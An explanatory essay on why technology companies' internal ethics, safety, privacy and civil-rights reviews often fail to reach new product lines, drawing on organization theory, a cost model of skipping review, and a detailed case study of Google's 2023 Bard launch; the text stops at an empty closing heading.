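# Why internal review functions fail to extend to a company's newest products

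## What internal review is and what it needs in order to reach a new product

Internal review is a technology company's own assessment, before release, of whether a product could harm people. The staff who do it, called the review function, are separate from those who build and sell the product. Reviews usually lead up to a launch gate, a point in development that a product may not pass until a named check is complete. Google, Microsoft and Meta all publicly describe such checks. But journalists, former employees and witnesses in lawsuits have described products at these companies, and at OpenAI, that skipped the check, went ahead against the reviewers' advice, or passed and still did harm.

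Many of these cases concern a new product line, meaning a product that differs in kind from what the company sold before and is usually built by a new or separate group. It is odd that review fails there, because a company understands its newest products least and one would expect it to check them most closely.

### The kinds of review function

Companies use different names for the work, but most of it falls under five headings:

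- Ethics or responsible innovation staff ask whether the company should build the product in this form at all, and whom it could hurt in ways that no existing rule covers.
- Trust and safety staff set and enforce rules against abuse, so before a launch they check how people could use the product to harass, defraud or exploit others, children above all.
- Privacy reviewers check what personal data the product collects, who can see it and what the company does with it afterwards.
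- Civil-rights reviewers check whether the product treats people worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait.
- Catastrophic-risk testers check whether an AI model could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, for instance with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, or could slip out of its operators' control.

The boundaries between these functions change. Meta (2025) said its Privacy Review evaluated new features and data practices for privacy risks and developed ways to reduce them. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) announced that the company was expanding it into a Risk Review that also covers safety and security. Civil-rights review does not always have its own team. At Microsoft, some of that work happens within general AI review, where staff measure, among other things, whether models represent people fairly.

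Ethics teams have the vaguest brief, and their members tend to describe it as translating principles into practice. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team recalled colleagues reading the company's AI principles and saying "I don't know how this applies." The former member said the team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed.

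### A chatbot from proposal to launch

A hypothetical company has a popular messaging app, and a small new group there wants to add a chatbot. The chatbot would appear in the same list as a user's friends and answer at any hour.

The group begins with a proposal and an intake form. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's version of this step as a small set of factual questions, after which software directs the employee to the requirements that fit the answers. The answers on such a form can affect how much review a product gets. If the product manager enters the chatbot as a feature of the messaging app, it may inherit the checks that the app passed years ago. If it is entered as a new product that holds open-ended conversations, several teams get a request to review it.

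The ethics reviewer is most useful at this stage, while the idea is still easy to change. The reviewer could demand that the bot never pose as a human, or that the group drop a planned "girlfriend" persona. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy now requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and sets boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young users.

Once there is a design, the privacy reviewer asks whether the bot can read a user's chats with friends, who never agreed to talk to it. The reviewer could reasonably require the company to block the bot from reading those chats, ask permission before using conversations for training, and add a working delete button.

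Trust and safety staff need a working version of the product to attack. They pose as a thirteen-year-old, a stalker or someone planning suicide, and see how it responds. They could demand filters, an age limit, a way to report bad answers and enough people to read the reports. The civil-rights reviewer can use the same version, asking the same questions under names or in dialects that suggest different demographic groups and comparing the replies. If the bot steers women toward lower-paid jobs, the product group has to fix the career advice or remove it.

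Catastrophic-risk testing happens elsewhere, on the model underneath the chatbot. If the messaging company rents that model from an AI lab, the lab's staff probably tested it months earlier without considering this app or its teenage users. They could have demanded safeguards or held the model back, but they had no say over the girlfriend persona.

A launch gate is the point where a company decides whether to release a product, and Google has more than one. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, approves model releases, while products that use the models go through other forums and central expert reviews. The outcome depends on who holds the decision right, the recognized power to approve, delay or stop a launch. Suppose the trust and safety reviewer wants age checks and four more weeks. If the reviewer holds the decision right,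 the reviewer delays the launch. If the head of the chatbot group holds it, the reviewer's finding is advice, which the head weighs against a rival's launch date.

Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, shows roughly how review of a new product can work. Microsoft says the agent needed closer review because it acts on its own. Its builders tested it together with reviewers and made it ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. They released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to everyone in June.

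### Scope, information, authority and capacity

The scope rule decides which products need a review, and the rest of the process makes no difference to a product that doesn't need one. Microsoft requires its closer "Sensitive Use" review when foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The invented chatbot arguably qualifies under psychological injury, but only if somebody imagines a lonely teenager talking to it late at night. Criteria that depend on foreseeable effects are hardest to apply when nobody has seen the effects yet. Microsoft seems to accept this, since in 2025 it set up an Emerging Technologies program for capabilities, such as AI memory, whose risks its formal policy may not yet address.

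When a new product falls outside the scope of internal review, outsiders see that nobody can produce a review and that the company calls the launch a test or a preview. Sometimes a dispute over whether the review requirement applied also becomes public. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered no. Her testimony concerns what Altman said about the scope of review and does not establish that the model went without it.

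Reviewers also need information, which they get by seeing and testing the product themselves. A slide deck will not show them that a chatbot starts flirting after forty messages. Google's content red team, whose members attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, completed over 350 exercises in 2025, and a separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system such as advanced agents. When reviewers lack this information, the public sees harms that an afternoon of testing would have exposed, or hears from staff that nobody was monitoring the product. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

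Authority means that a reviewer's finding can change the launch. Written promises of this authority are easy to find. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a collection of company disclosures, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment of a model if it finds a severe risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The typical sign that reviewers lacked authority is a memo from before the launch in which they described the harm. Microsoft's ethics and society team wrote one in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool. The team had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that the company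 did neither before launching in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true, since a company can respond to a memo without adopting its main proposals.

Finally, internal review needs capacity, meaning enough staff and time. Protti says Meta conducts "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, about ten per working day, plus more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. To manage its volume, Meta has AI make the first pass in most cases, which is supposed to free experts for novel and high-impact products. Whether a new product line reaches those experts then depends largely on whether the first pass recognizes it as novel.

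A shortage of capacity shows up as short test periods, backlogs and teams far too small for their task, but it is also the easiest of the four to overstate. When OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-4o in 2024, a company representative conceded that the time for safety testing would be tight. In a Sun Journal article, the representative also described dry runs in the preceding weeks, human evaluators on standby in several cities, and a plan to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A compressed review with a fallback is worse than an unhurried one, but it still serves a purpose.

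A new product line can fall short on all four at once. The intake form was written before the product existed, there are no tests for it, the team building it has no settled relationship with any reviewer, and the people who could judge it are busy with products that already have users.

### No review, an overruled review, a review that approved harm

News reports tend to use the phrase "launched despite safety concerns" for three different events that need different fixes.

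Sometimes no review took place. The clearest case is Microsoft's test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review such releases, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays a *New Yorker* investigation. A member of OpenAI's own board of directors heard of the test informally, after a board meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, also says the safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft may well have run checks of its own.

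In other cases, reviewers examined the product and objected but were overruled. Accounts of Google's 2023 launch of its chatbot Bard describe this happening. Bing Image Creator is another example if the employees' account is right, but probably not if Microsoft's is.

A review can also proceed without resistance and still approve something harmful. According to a Reuters report carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved chatbot rules that permitted romantic roleplay with children. Meta later called the passage an error and removed it.

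Widening the scope rule would have helped in India but not with Meta's chatbot rules, which the right departments had already reviewed. Giving reviewers a veto helps only when they object and management overrides them. When reviewers approve something harmful, the company has to change the criteria or who applies them.

The available facts do not always show which event occurred. Hagey's book also reports that Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee might have rejected the other two or never reviewed them, and these would be different failures.

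### What the evidence can and cannot support

Nearly all of these cases became public against the company's wishes. Platformer drew on former staff and leaked audio of a meeting, and Murati spoke under oath in a lawsuit. Such sources know a great deal, but they usually saw only one part of the process and often have a grievance or a side in a dispute. Company denials are not a reliable check on their accounts. Microsoft first told the *New York Times* that its tests in India had not involved GPT-4, and did not confirm that they had until after the *New Yorker* published.

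Current employees have reasons to keep quiet. In October 2026, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Putting concerns in writing is also risky, because a memo describing a danger can come out in court. A careful reviewer might therefore raise the most important objection aloud in a meeting, leaving no written record for reporters or historians.

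The larger distortion comes from selection, because a reviewer who wins has nothing to leak. If the trust and safety reviewer at the invented company gets the age checks, the chatbot launches with them and nobody writes an article. Real examples of reviewers winning come almost entirely from the companies. Microsoft says testers of an image model, MAI-Image-1, found that it could put children in a picture when the prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline." The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* noted that Microsoft also claimed to have declined to build or deploy certain AI applications, but outsiders have little way to check a claim about products that were never released.

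Few stops are publicly known, and all are recent. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in AI training. It had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. This was the company's first pause in any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September it halted the rollout of a new model. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed that decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies reach such decisions.

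The cases can therefore show how review fails, sometimes in close detail, but not how often. Comparing a few dozen documented failures with tens of thousands of reviews a year at one company would not give a reliable failure rate, because most failures would never come to light and the totals count every review held, whether or not it improved the launch.

The same problem affects the claim that review is weakest for the newest products. Reporters write about new products, and employees leak about launches they think matter. If a company skipped the review of a minor change to its settings page, hardly anyone would notice. Some of the apparent pattern may come from where people are looking, so a list of cases is not enough to establish it. Supporting the claim also requires reasons to expect review to be missing from new ventures, based on how companies set them up.

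## Why companies free new ventures from their existing rules

Management scholars have long advised large companies to protect new ventures from the parent company's ordinary procedures. They were thinking mainly of budgets, sales targets and hiring. But internal review is also an ordinary procedure, and a company that follows the advice without much care may exempt a venture from review too.

### The case for separation

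The organization theorist James March (1991) made the general argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He distinguishes exploration, such as experimenting and searching for new ideas, from exploitation, which means refining and producing what a company already knows how to make. Companies need both, but the two compete for the same money and staff. Exploitation tends to win because its returns are more certain, arrive sooner and appear closer to the people who did the work. It also reinforces itself, since a company gets better at an activity with practice and earns more from it. As a result, a company can become so good at an inferior activity that it never properly tries a better one.

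March illustrates part of this with a simulation. Fifty employees hold beliefs about 30 true-or-false statements, and the company has its own official beliefs, which March calls its code. Employees gradually adopt the code, while the company updates the code to reflect the beliefs of employees who are right more often than the code is. Over repeated runs, companies whose employees adopted the code slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs, because the code can improve only while some employees still disagree with it. This is a good reason to keep some people away from the company's habits of thought. It is a weaker reason to exempt them from its procedures, since an employee who doubts the company's beliefs about its customers can still fill in an intake form.

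Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) explains why even well-run firms miss new markets. Such firms listen to their best customers and fund what those customers will pay for. A new market is small at first and serves different customers, so proposals to enter it keep losing out to other projects for funding. Christensen recommended setting up a separate organization, small enough for small orders to matter.

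Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman thought that separation alone was not enough. They recommended what they call an ambidextrous organization, in which the new unit has its own processes, structure and culture but its leaders are closely tied to the company's senior management. O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries:

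| Design | Position in the company | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the regular departments and management | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the company, outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the company's organization and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | Independent unit, tied to senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

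The gap is very large, but the numbers call for some caution. A quarter of seven projects is not a whole number, so the 25% cannot be exact. Success could mean commercial results or only the practical use of something learned. Companies able to run an ambidextrous design may also have already had better managers. Results from projects that changed design partway through reduce this last concern somewhat. Seven of the eight that moved to the ambidextrous design improved substantially, and two of the three that left it got substantially worse. But companies tend to reorganize projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway.

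However, the functional design did just as well when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. O'Reilly and Tushman measured the success of the innovation and the health of the existing business, but did not separately measure harm to customers.

One of O'Reilly and Tushman's main examples is the newspaper *USA Today*. In 1995 it set up its website as a nearly independent operation, on a different floor and with outside hires. The website made a small profit, but the newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it. It ran short of cash and lost staff. The website's head wanted a complete spin-off. The publisher instead kept the unit separate but required the heads of print, online and television to meet every day and share a bonus program. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) later presented this kind of design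 as a way of "resolving the innovator's dilemma."

### How separation weakens review

March, Christensen, and O'Reilly and Tushman were writing about innovation, so applying their work to review functions is an inference. So is applying the work of the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that new organizations are especially likely to fail, a pattern he called the liability of newness. Ruef (2002) summarizes the argument in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, explaining that a new organization still has to develop standard procedures and relations of trust, and its members have to learn new roles. Later studies found mixed patterns, including some in which the risk of failure starts low and peaks after a "honeymoon" period. In *“The liability of newness” revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) argued that most researchers had begun observing firms too late, because they sampled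 from registers of firms that had already survived the founding process. Using a panel that followed American startups from the founders' first steps, they found a much higher early risk of failure than previous research had.

Stinchcombe (2000), in a reprint of *Social structure and organizations*, was writing about whole organizations, such as armies and political parties. A product group inside a large company already has a payroll and a legal department, but it has no history with the reviewers. The manager of an old product knows which privacy reviewer to call, and the reviewer knows which engineer will answer candidly. When the product is new, each side may assume that the other will make contact, so a review can be missed without anyone deciding to avoid it. Yang and Aldrich point out that founders can acquire routines by hiring accountants and lawyers who bring their own. By the same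 logic, a company could assign an experienced reviewer to a venture in its first week.

Some ventures start before the company has officially decided to pursue them. Robert Burgelman, a strategy scholar at Stanford, studied this inside one large, diversified company in the 1970s. In *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management* (1983), he found that variety in a company's strategy comes mainly from initiatives that operating staff start on their own. Looking back on that work in *Unplugged* (2015), he explains that nobody can yet tell how such an initiative relates to the official strategy. If the venture goes well, senior managers try to persuade top management to amend the strategy to fit the venture.

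Burgelman does not discuss review, but his account suggests a problem for the rules that decide which projects get reviewed. Companies usually write these rules with their official products in mind. A rule that applies only to large budgets would also miss many new ventures, because Burgelman observes that familiar projects can be huge while unfamiliar ones start small. Intel spends billions of dollars on manufacturing for a new microprocessor, a kind of project it understands well. A venture outside the official strategy may cost very little, but it always involves something the company is not sure it can do.

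Burgelman (1985), in *Managing the new venture division*, found that when companies put ventures in a separate division, differences in administrative processes caused problems wherever that division dealt with the rest of the firm. Internal review is plausibly one of those points of contact. This does not help explain why review is missing when the chief executive orders a product in response to a rival, because that product is official strategy from the start.

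In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organizations adopt many departments and procedures, such as safety and pollution programs, because outsiders expect them. Having the program earns legitimacy whether or not it works. When the formal rules get in the way of the work, organizations often keep the rules but let staff depart from them. This gap between formal rules and what staff do, called decoupling, lasts because organizations replace inspection with "a logic of confidence and good faith."

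Meyer and Rowan were not writing about new products in particular, and decoupling alone would predict weak review everywhere in a company. New products fare worse because outsiders can't check them. Regulators, journalists and users can test an established product against the company's promises, but not one they have never heard of, so before launch a company can get the full benefit of having a review office without sending the product there. Decoupling is also hard to tell apart from slowness, since a company whose rules don't cover a product in its third month may just not have updated them yet.

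Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, did the work closest to this subject when she studied safety decisions at NASA. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way that dividing an organization into separate groups and levels keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. SuperSummary's study guide to her book on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster describes obstacles to passing information between work groups and especially up the hierarchy.

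According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the contractor that built the shuttle's boosters advised against launching below 53°F because cold could damage the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. All seven crew members died. But Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* stresses a different part of Vaughan's explanation: the engineers did speak up, but the relevant information never came together in one place, and the organization had already come to see the problem as normal. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that when the shuttle *Columbia* was damaged at launch in 2003, NASA managers turned down engineers' request for satellite images, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

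Vaughan notes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that a chain of individually legitimate acts can break a rule without some of the people involved knowing. This can happen with new product lines, and a separate venture adds one more boundary for information to cross. At the hypothetical messaging company, the AI lab, the privacy reviewer and the app's safety staff could all do their jobs without any of them looking at a flirtatious bot in a teenager's list of friends.

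The idea that people come to accept a warning sign as normal applies less well to new products. NASA had already flown with damaged seals without an accident, whereas a new product has no such record to reassure anyone.

### When skipping a review pays

A venture's managers may know about the review, understand its purpose and still do better by avoiding it. Suppose a review takes six weeks and each week of delay costs the product group $2 million in lost sales, or $12 million in total. The review cuts the chance of a serious harm from 10% to 4%, and that harm would cost the company $400 million in settlements, fines and lost customers. The six-point reduction saves the company an expected $24 million, which is more than the $12 million in lost sales, so the company should hold the review.

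Only a quarter of the harm shows up in the group's own results, because headquarters pays the settlements and other products lose customers too. The review is therefore worth $6 million to the group and costs it $12 million. If the head of the group is judged on those results and decides whether to do the review, the group skips it.

In general, the group will want a review when

*s × d × H > w × c*

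where *s* is the group's share of the harm, *d* is the drop in the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *w* is the number of weeks and *c* is the cost of each week's delay. Changing one figure at a time gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Change | Value of review to group | Cost to group | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | Skip |
| Group bears 60% of the harm | 14.4 | 12 | Review |
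| Review takes two weeks | 6 | 4 | Review |
| Company repays two-thirds of the delay cost | 6 | 4 | Review |
| Group pays $8 million if it launches unreviewed | 14 | 12 | Review |
| Possible harm is $1 billion | 15 | 12 | Review |
| Review removes the risk entirely | 10 | 12 | Skip |

In the last row, even a perfect review is worth only $10 million to this group, so hiring better reviewers after a scandal does little to change the group's choice. Speeding up the review does more, because the choice reverses once the review takes less than three weeks, provided it still catches as much. The company can also give the decision to someone who answers for the full $400 million. The review then happens even if the group doesn't want it, although the group can still be slow to hand over information.

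Bonuses also affect whether managers want a review. O'Reilly and Tushman's other main example, the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision, rewarded managers mainly for the performance of the whole company. A manager who received 0.1% of company profit would want the review, because they would expect to gain $24,000 from it and lose $12,000. *USA Today*'s shared bonus depended on growth targets across its three media. That kind of bonus gives managers less reason to want a review, because it rewards an early launch and the company may pay the bonus before the harm occurs.

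The same calculation suggests why new groups are more tempted than old ones to avoid review. An established product has a large business to lose in a scandal, while a venture worth $50 million can't lose more than that, however much it damages its parent. That limit is an eighth of the harm in the example, so the review is worth only $3 million to the venture. Delay also costs more when a rival is about to launch. March's explanation of why companies neglect exploration fits review well: the burdens are immediate and fall on the group, while the benefits are uncertain, distant and mostly go to other parts of the company.

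The company's own calculation can go wrong in the same way. The $400 million includes only what the company would pay. If customers would suffer another $400 million in losses that they never recover, the review is worth $48 million to the company and its customers combined. A fifteen-week review costing $30 million would then be worthwhile overall, but the company would still refuse it.

Vaughan is skeptical of models like this one, in which people calmly weigh the gains from misconduct against the costs. She cites an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations that found evidence of careful weighing in only two, and argues that people in organizations mostly follow routines. She also cites research suggesting that managers take fewer risks when the stakes are larger, which would make a $400 million harm harder to ignore than the arithmetic implies. Nobody knows before a review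 that the risk is 10%. The model is more useful for designing incentives than for guessing what a particular manager was thinking, since a routine of skipping reviews will last more easily where skipping them is profitable.

### Does a separate venture need an exemption?

Exempting new units from a company's existing rules can make sense. O'Reilly and Tushman want to stop "business as usual" from overwhelming these units, and a six-week review designed for mature products could do that. Ciba Vision let its new units choose their own reward systems and process for moving from development to manufacturing.

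But the freest units in O'Reilly and Tushman's study did not succeed. All four unsupported teams failed, and *USA Today*'s website struggled until the company tied it more closely to the rest of the business. Binns and Tushman also say that an exploratory unit is not a spinout and should keep "targeted integration" with the core business. That design allows review to be one of the links. Ciba Vision's new units had their own staff and finance departments but still had to satisfy an outside check, because they worked on contact lenses and a drug for eye disease, which generally need a regulator's clearance before sale.

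This evidence is indirect, because O'Reilly and Tushman did not compare reviewed ventures with unreviewed ones. But the benefits they describe come from a venture having its own people, goals and ways of working. A venture can have all of these and still need approval before it launches a product, much as banks let a trading desk run its own business but require approval of new products.

Small trials have the strongest case for an exemption. If a trial has so few users that the worst outcome would cost $20 million, cutting the risk of that outcome by six percentage points is worth $1.2 million, and a $12 million review would be a waste. It would be sensible for a company to give such trials a quick check instead. It would have to limit them by the number of users and the harm they could suffer, because a group that wants to avoid review can call almost anything a trial. Microsoft's release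 of GPT-4 in India was also a test, although its users didn't know they were part of one.

For a full launch, starting the review earlier is better than granting an exemption. A reviewer who joins at the proposal stage can do much of the work while engineers are still building the product. If the review then delays the launch by only two weeks, the group in the example has reason to ask for it.

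## How scope rules leave new products out: Google's chatbot launch

If a review happens only when a product group asks for one, it depends on the group's incentives. A compulsory scope rule removes that choice by requiring a review of every product with a given characteristic, such as recognizing faces or serving children. The group answers a factual question on an intake form and doesn't have to judge its own product.

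Scope rules leave new products out in three main ways. Some rules make review optional, so a group in a hurry never asks for it. Others require review only for a list of product types that worried the company in the past, and the new product isn't on the list. Others apply only to launches, and the company calls the release a test, a preview or an experiment.

Google released its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in March 2023. Bard was reviewed, and two reviewers wanted to stop the release. The case is mainly about Google's labeling of Bard as an experiment, which affected what the review could decide.

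### What Google had to review in early 2023

In 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which include avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and set up a central Responsible Innovation team to apply them. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) said the company "encouraged" all employees to use the review process. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were voluntary, with a few exceptions. In the table below, the rows on privacy and large language models come from Google's update, and the others come from the employees.

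| Type of work | Review |
|---|---|
| Research papers | Compulsory |
| Google Cloud's products and customer deals | Compulsory |
| AI research on biometrics, identity features or children | Compulsory "sensitive topics" review by the Responsible Innovation team |
| All projects | Privacy review |
| Large language models | Full AI Principles review before launch |
| Other AI products and features | Voluntary ethics review |

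Whether a product had to undergo ethics review depended partly on which division offered it. A bank that wanted a custom AI system from Google Cloud needed unanimous approval from a committee of four senior executives. Cloud also had a policy against building custom tools for judging creditworthiness, because they could disadvantage people by race or gender. But a free product for the general public, made by another division, might face no ethics review.

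The Responsible Innovation team's formal powers were modest. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says its reviewers gave "launch guidance," which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a more thorough rework of the product. They held hundreds of reviews that year, including some at the request of the teams behind Search, YouTube, Ads and the Google Assistant. All four were established products, where a scandal would do the most damage.

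In 2021, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives that handled the hardest cases, ruled on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, one of Google's large language models, so on a plain reading the ruling required a full review before Bard's launch.

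### From "code red" to release

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many Google executives saw it as a threat to the company's search business. In December Google declared a "code red." Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to an internal slide presentation described in a *New York Times* article carried by Khaleej Times. A fast track called "Green Lane" would push the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. Google would also find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work and "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

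Self-review is harder to defend than a fast track, because it returns the judgment to the people who gain from an early launch.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also decided to call the new products "experiments" because the public might then forgive their shortcomings.

That month Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told its members that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on several measures of readiness for the public, and engineers still had to reach 100% on some, including child safety. But Gennai suggested that the team might not need to insist on 99% for fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch.

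Neither of the thresholds she mentioned covered Bard's most obvious problem, its false answers. Google asked employees to try the chatbot shortly before release. One called it "a pathological liar." Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice could seriously injure or kill someone. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

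Complaints like these don't give an error rate, since people tend to share the worst answers they get. Some employees believed Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But in March two members of Gennai's team also concluded in a formal risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. They recommended blocking the release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprinted *New York Times* report. Gennai overruled them, and on March 21 Google began opening Bard to people in the United States and Britain.

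### What happened to the reviewers' recommendation

Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms." In her statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision wasn't solely hers. She had escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

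These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gennai could have both added risks to the document and deleted its conclusion. She told the *Times* that she left the conclusion out because Bard was an experiment and reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. The accounts do disagree about whether she made the risks sound milder. It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to block the launch, which they would presumably have wanted to know.

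On Gennai's account, Bard stayed inside the review process, but because it was labeled an experiment, reviewers only had to list its risks. Gennai gave a similar explanation that Bard was a preview and that demos didn't normally go through the usual review steps. An anonymous former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* rejected that explanation. Google replied that the former employee's claims were old, came from one person and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

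Google had put an earlier experiment with the same technology through several reviews. This was AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people outside the company try LaMDA. Those reviews may not have decided whether to release the app, but they make it harder to argue that experiments needed less scrutiny.

Escalation should protect a reviewer's objection by taking it to someone with less interest in the launch, but that probably didn't happen here. Gennai's description of the senior leaders closely matches Google's description of the Advanced Technology Review Council. If she meant the council, its members already knew what the company wanted, because Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had met with them after ChatGPT's release and told them to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the *Times* reviewed, Gennai recalled his message as "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns?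 Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced that people would have to sign up for the experiment, that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, and that a notice would warn users about mistakes. These limits probably prevented some harm. But Hsiao and Collins set no maximum number of users and no end date, and they named no result that would lead Google to withdraw Bard. They also promised to add more countries and languages over time, which makes the experiment sound like the first stage of an ordinary release.

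### Products that Google had held back

Google had refused to release similar products before, so reviewers may have had influence even without a veto. In 2020 the team behind Meena, an earlier chatbot, wanted to offer it to the public in some limited form. Google's leadership refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Meena became LaMDA, which had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022.

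The role of reviewers is clearer in the case of Imagen, a Google model that generates images from written descriptions. AI Principles reviewers recognized that it could produce deepfakes, pornography and violent images, and Google blocked it from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, partly because other companies' models had no such ban. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could identify the photorealistic ones, which allowed them to relax the ban as long as no face looked real. Google still did not release Imagen to the public. Its tests had found, among other problems, that the model tended to show people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

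Google's own report is the source for its reasons for holding back Imagen, and a company may prefer to say it withheld a product on principle when the product was unfinished. Imagen was also worse at depicting people than other subjects, so Google had a quality reason to wait. With chatbots, executives feared that a bad public demo would damage the company's reputation and the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. Before ChatGPT, concerns about harm and about the business mostly led to the same decision. Bard is better evidence of how much power the reviewers had, because by then executives had a strong reason to disagree with them.

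### The argument for releasing early

Some Google employees thought the public should get new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. Hsiao and Collins agreed, calling feedback from more people "the next critical step" for Bard. They had a point, since no group of testers can anticipate everything the public will ask. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users soon reported false and disturbing answers, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Bard had a limit on exchanges from the day it opened. Google may have learned from the experience of Microsoft's users, which would also show a benefit of waiting.

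Holding products back also had drawbacks. Before the code red, Google's engineers sometimes struggled to get access to the company's most advanced models, and they often tested ideas on other companies' models instead. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the researchers who had pushed for LaMDA's release, left in late 2021. The following year their startup, Character, released software that let people talk to chatbots playing famous figures or stock characters such as psychologists. The public soon had technology similar to the chatbot Google had refused to release, from a company over which Google's reviewers had no influence.

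However, feedback works best for mistakes that users can recognize and that do little damage before they are fixed. The launch announcement gave an example in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. A diver who follows dangerous advice may die before reporting it. Bias is also hard for users to notice, because each sees only their own conversations, and finding out whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice requires comparing many answers. The argument for learning from the public is therefore weak for fairness, where Gennai had suggested accepting a lower score.

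The argument also holds only if the company acts on the feedback it gets. Google already had feedback from its employees, some of whom had asked it not to launch.

### Launch review since Bard

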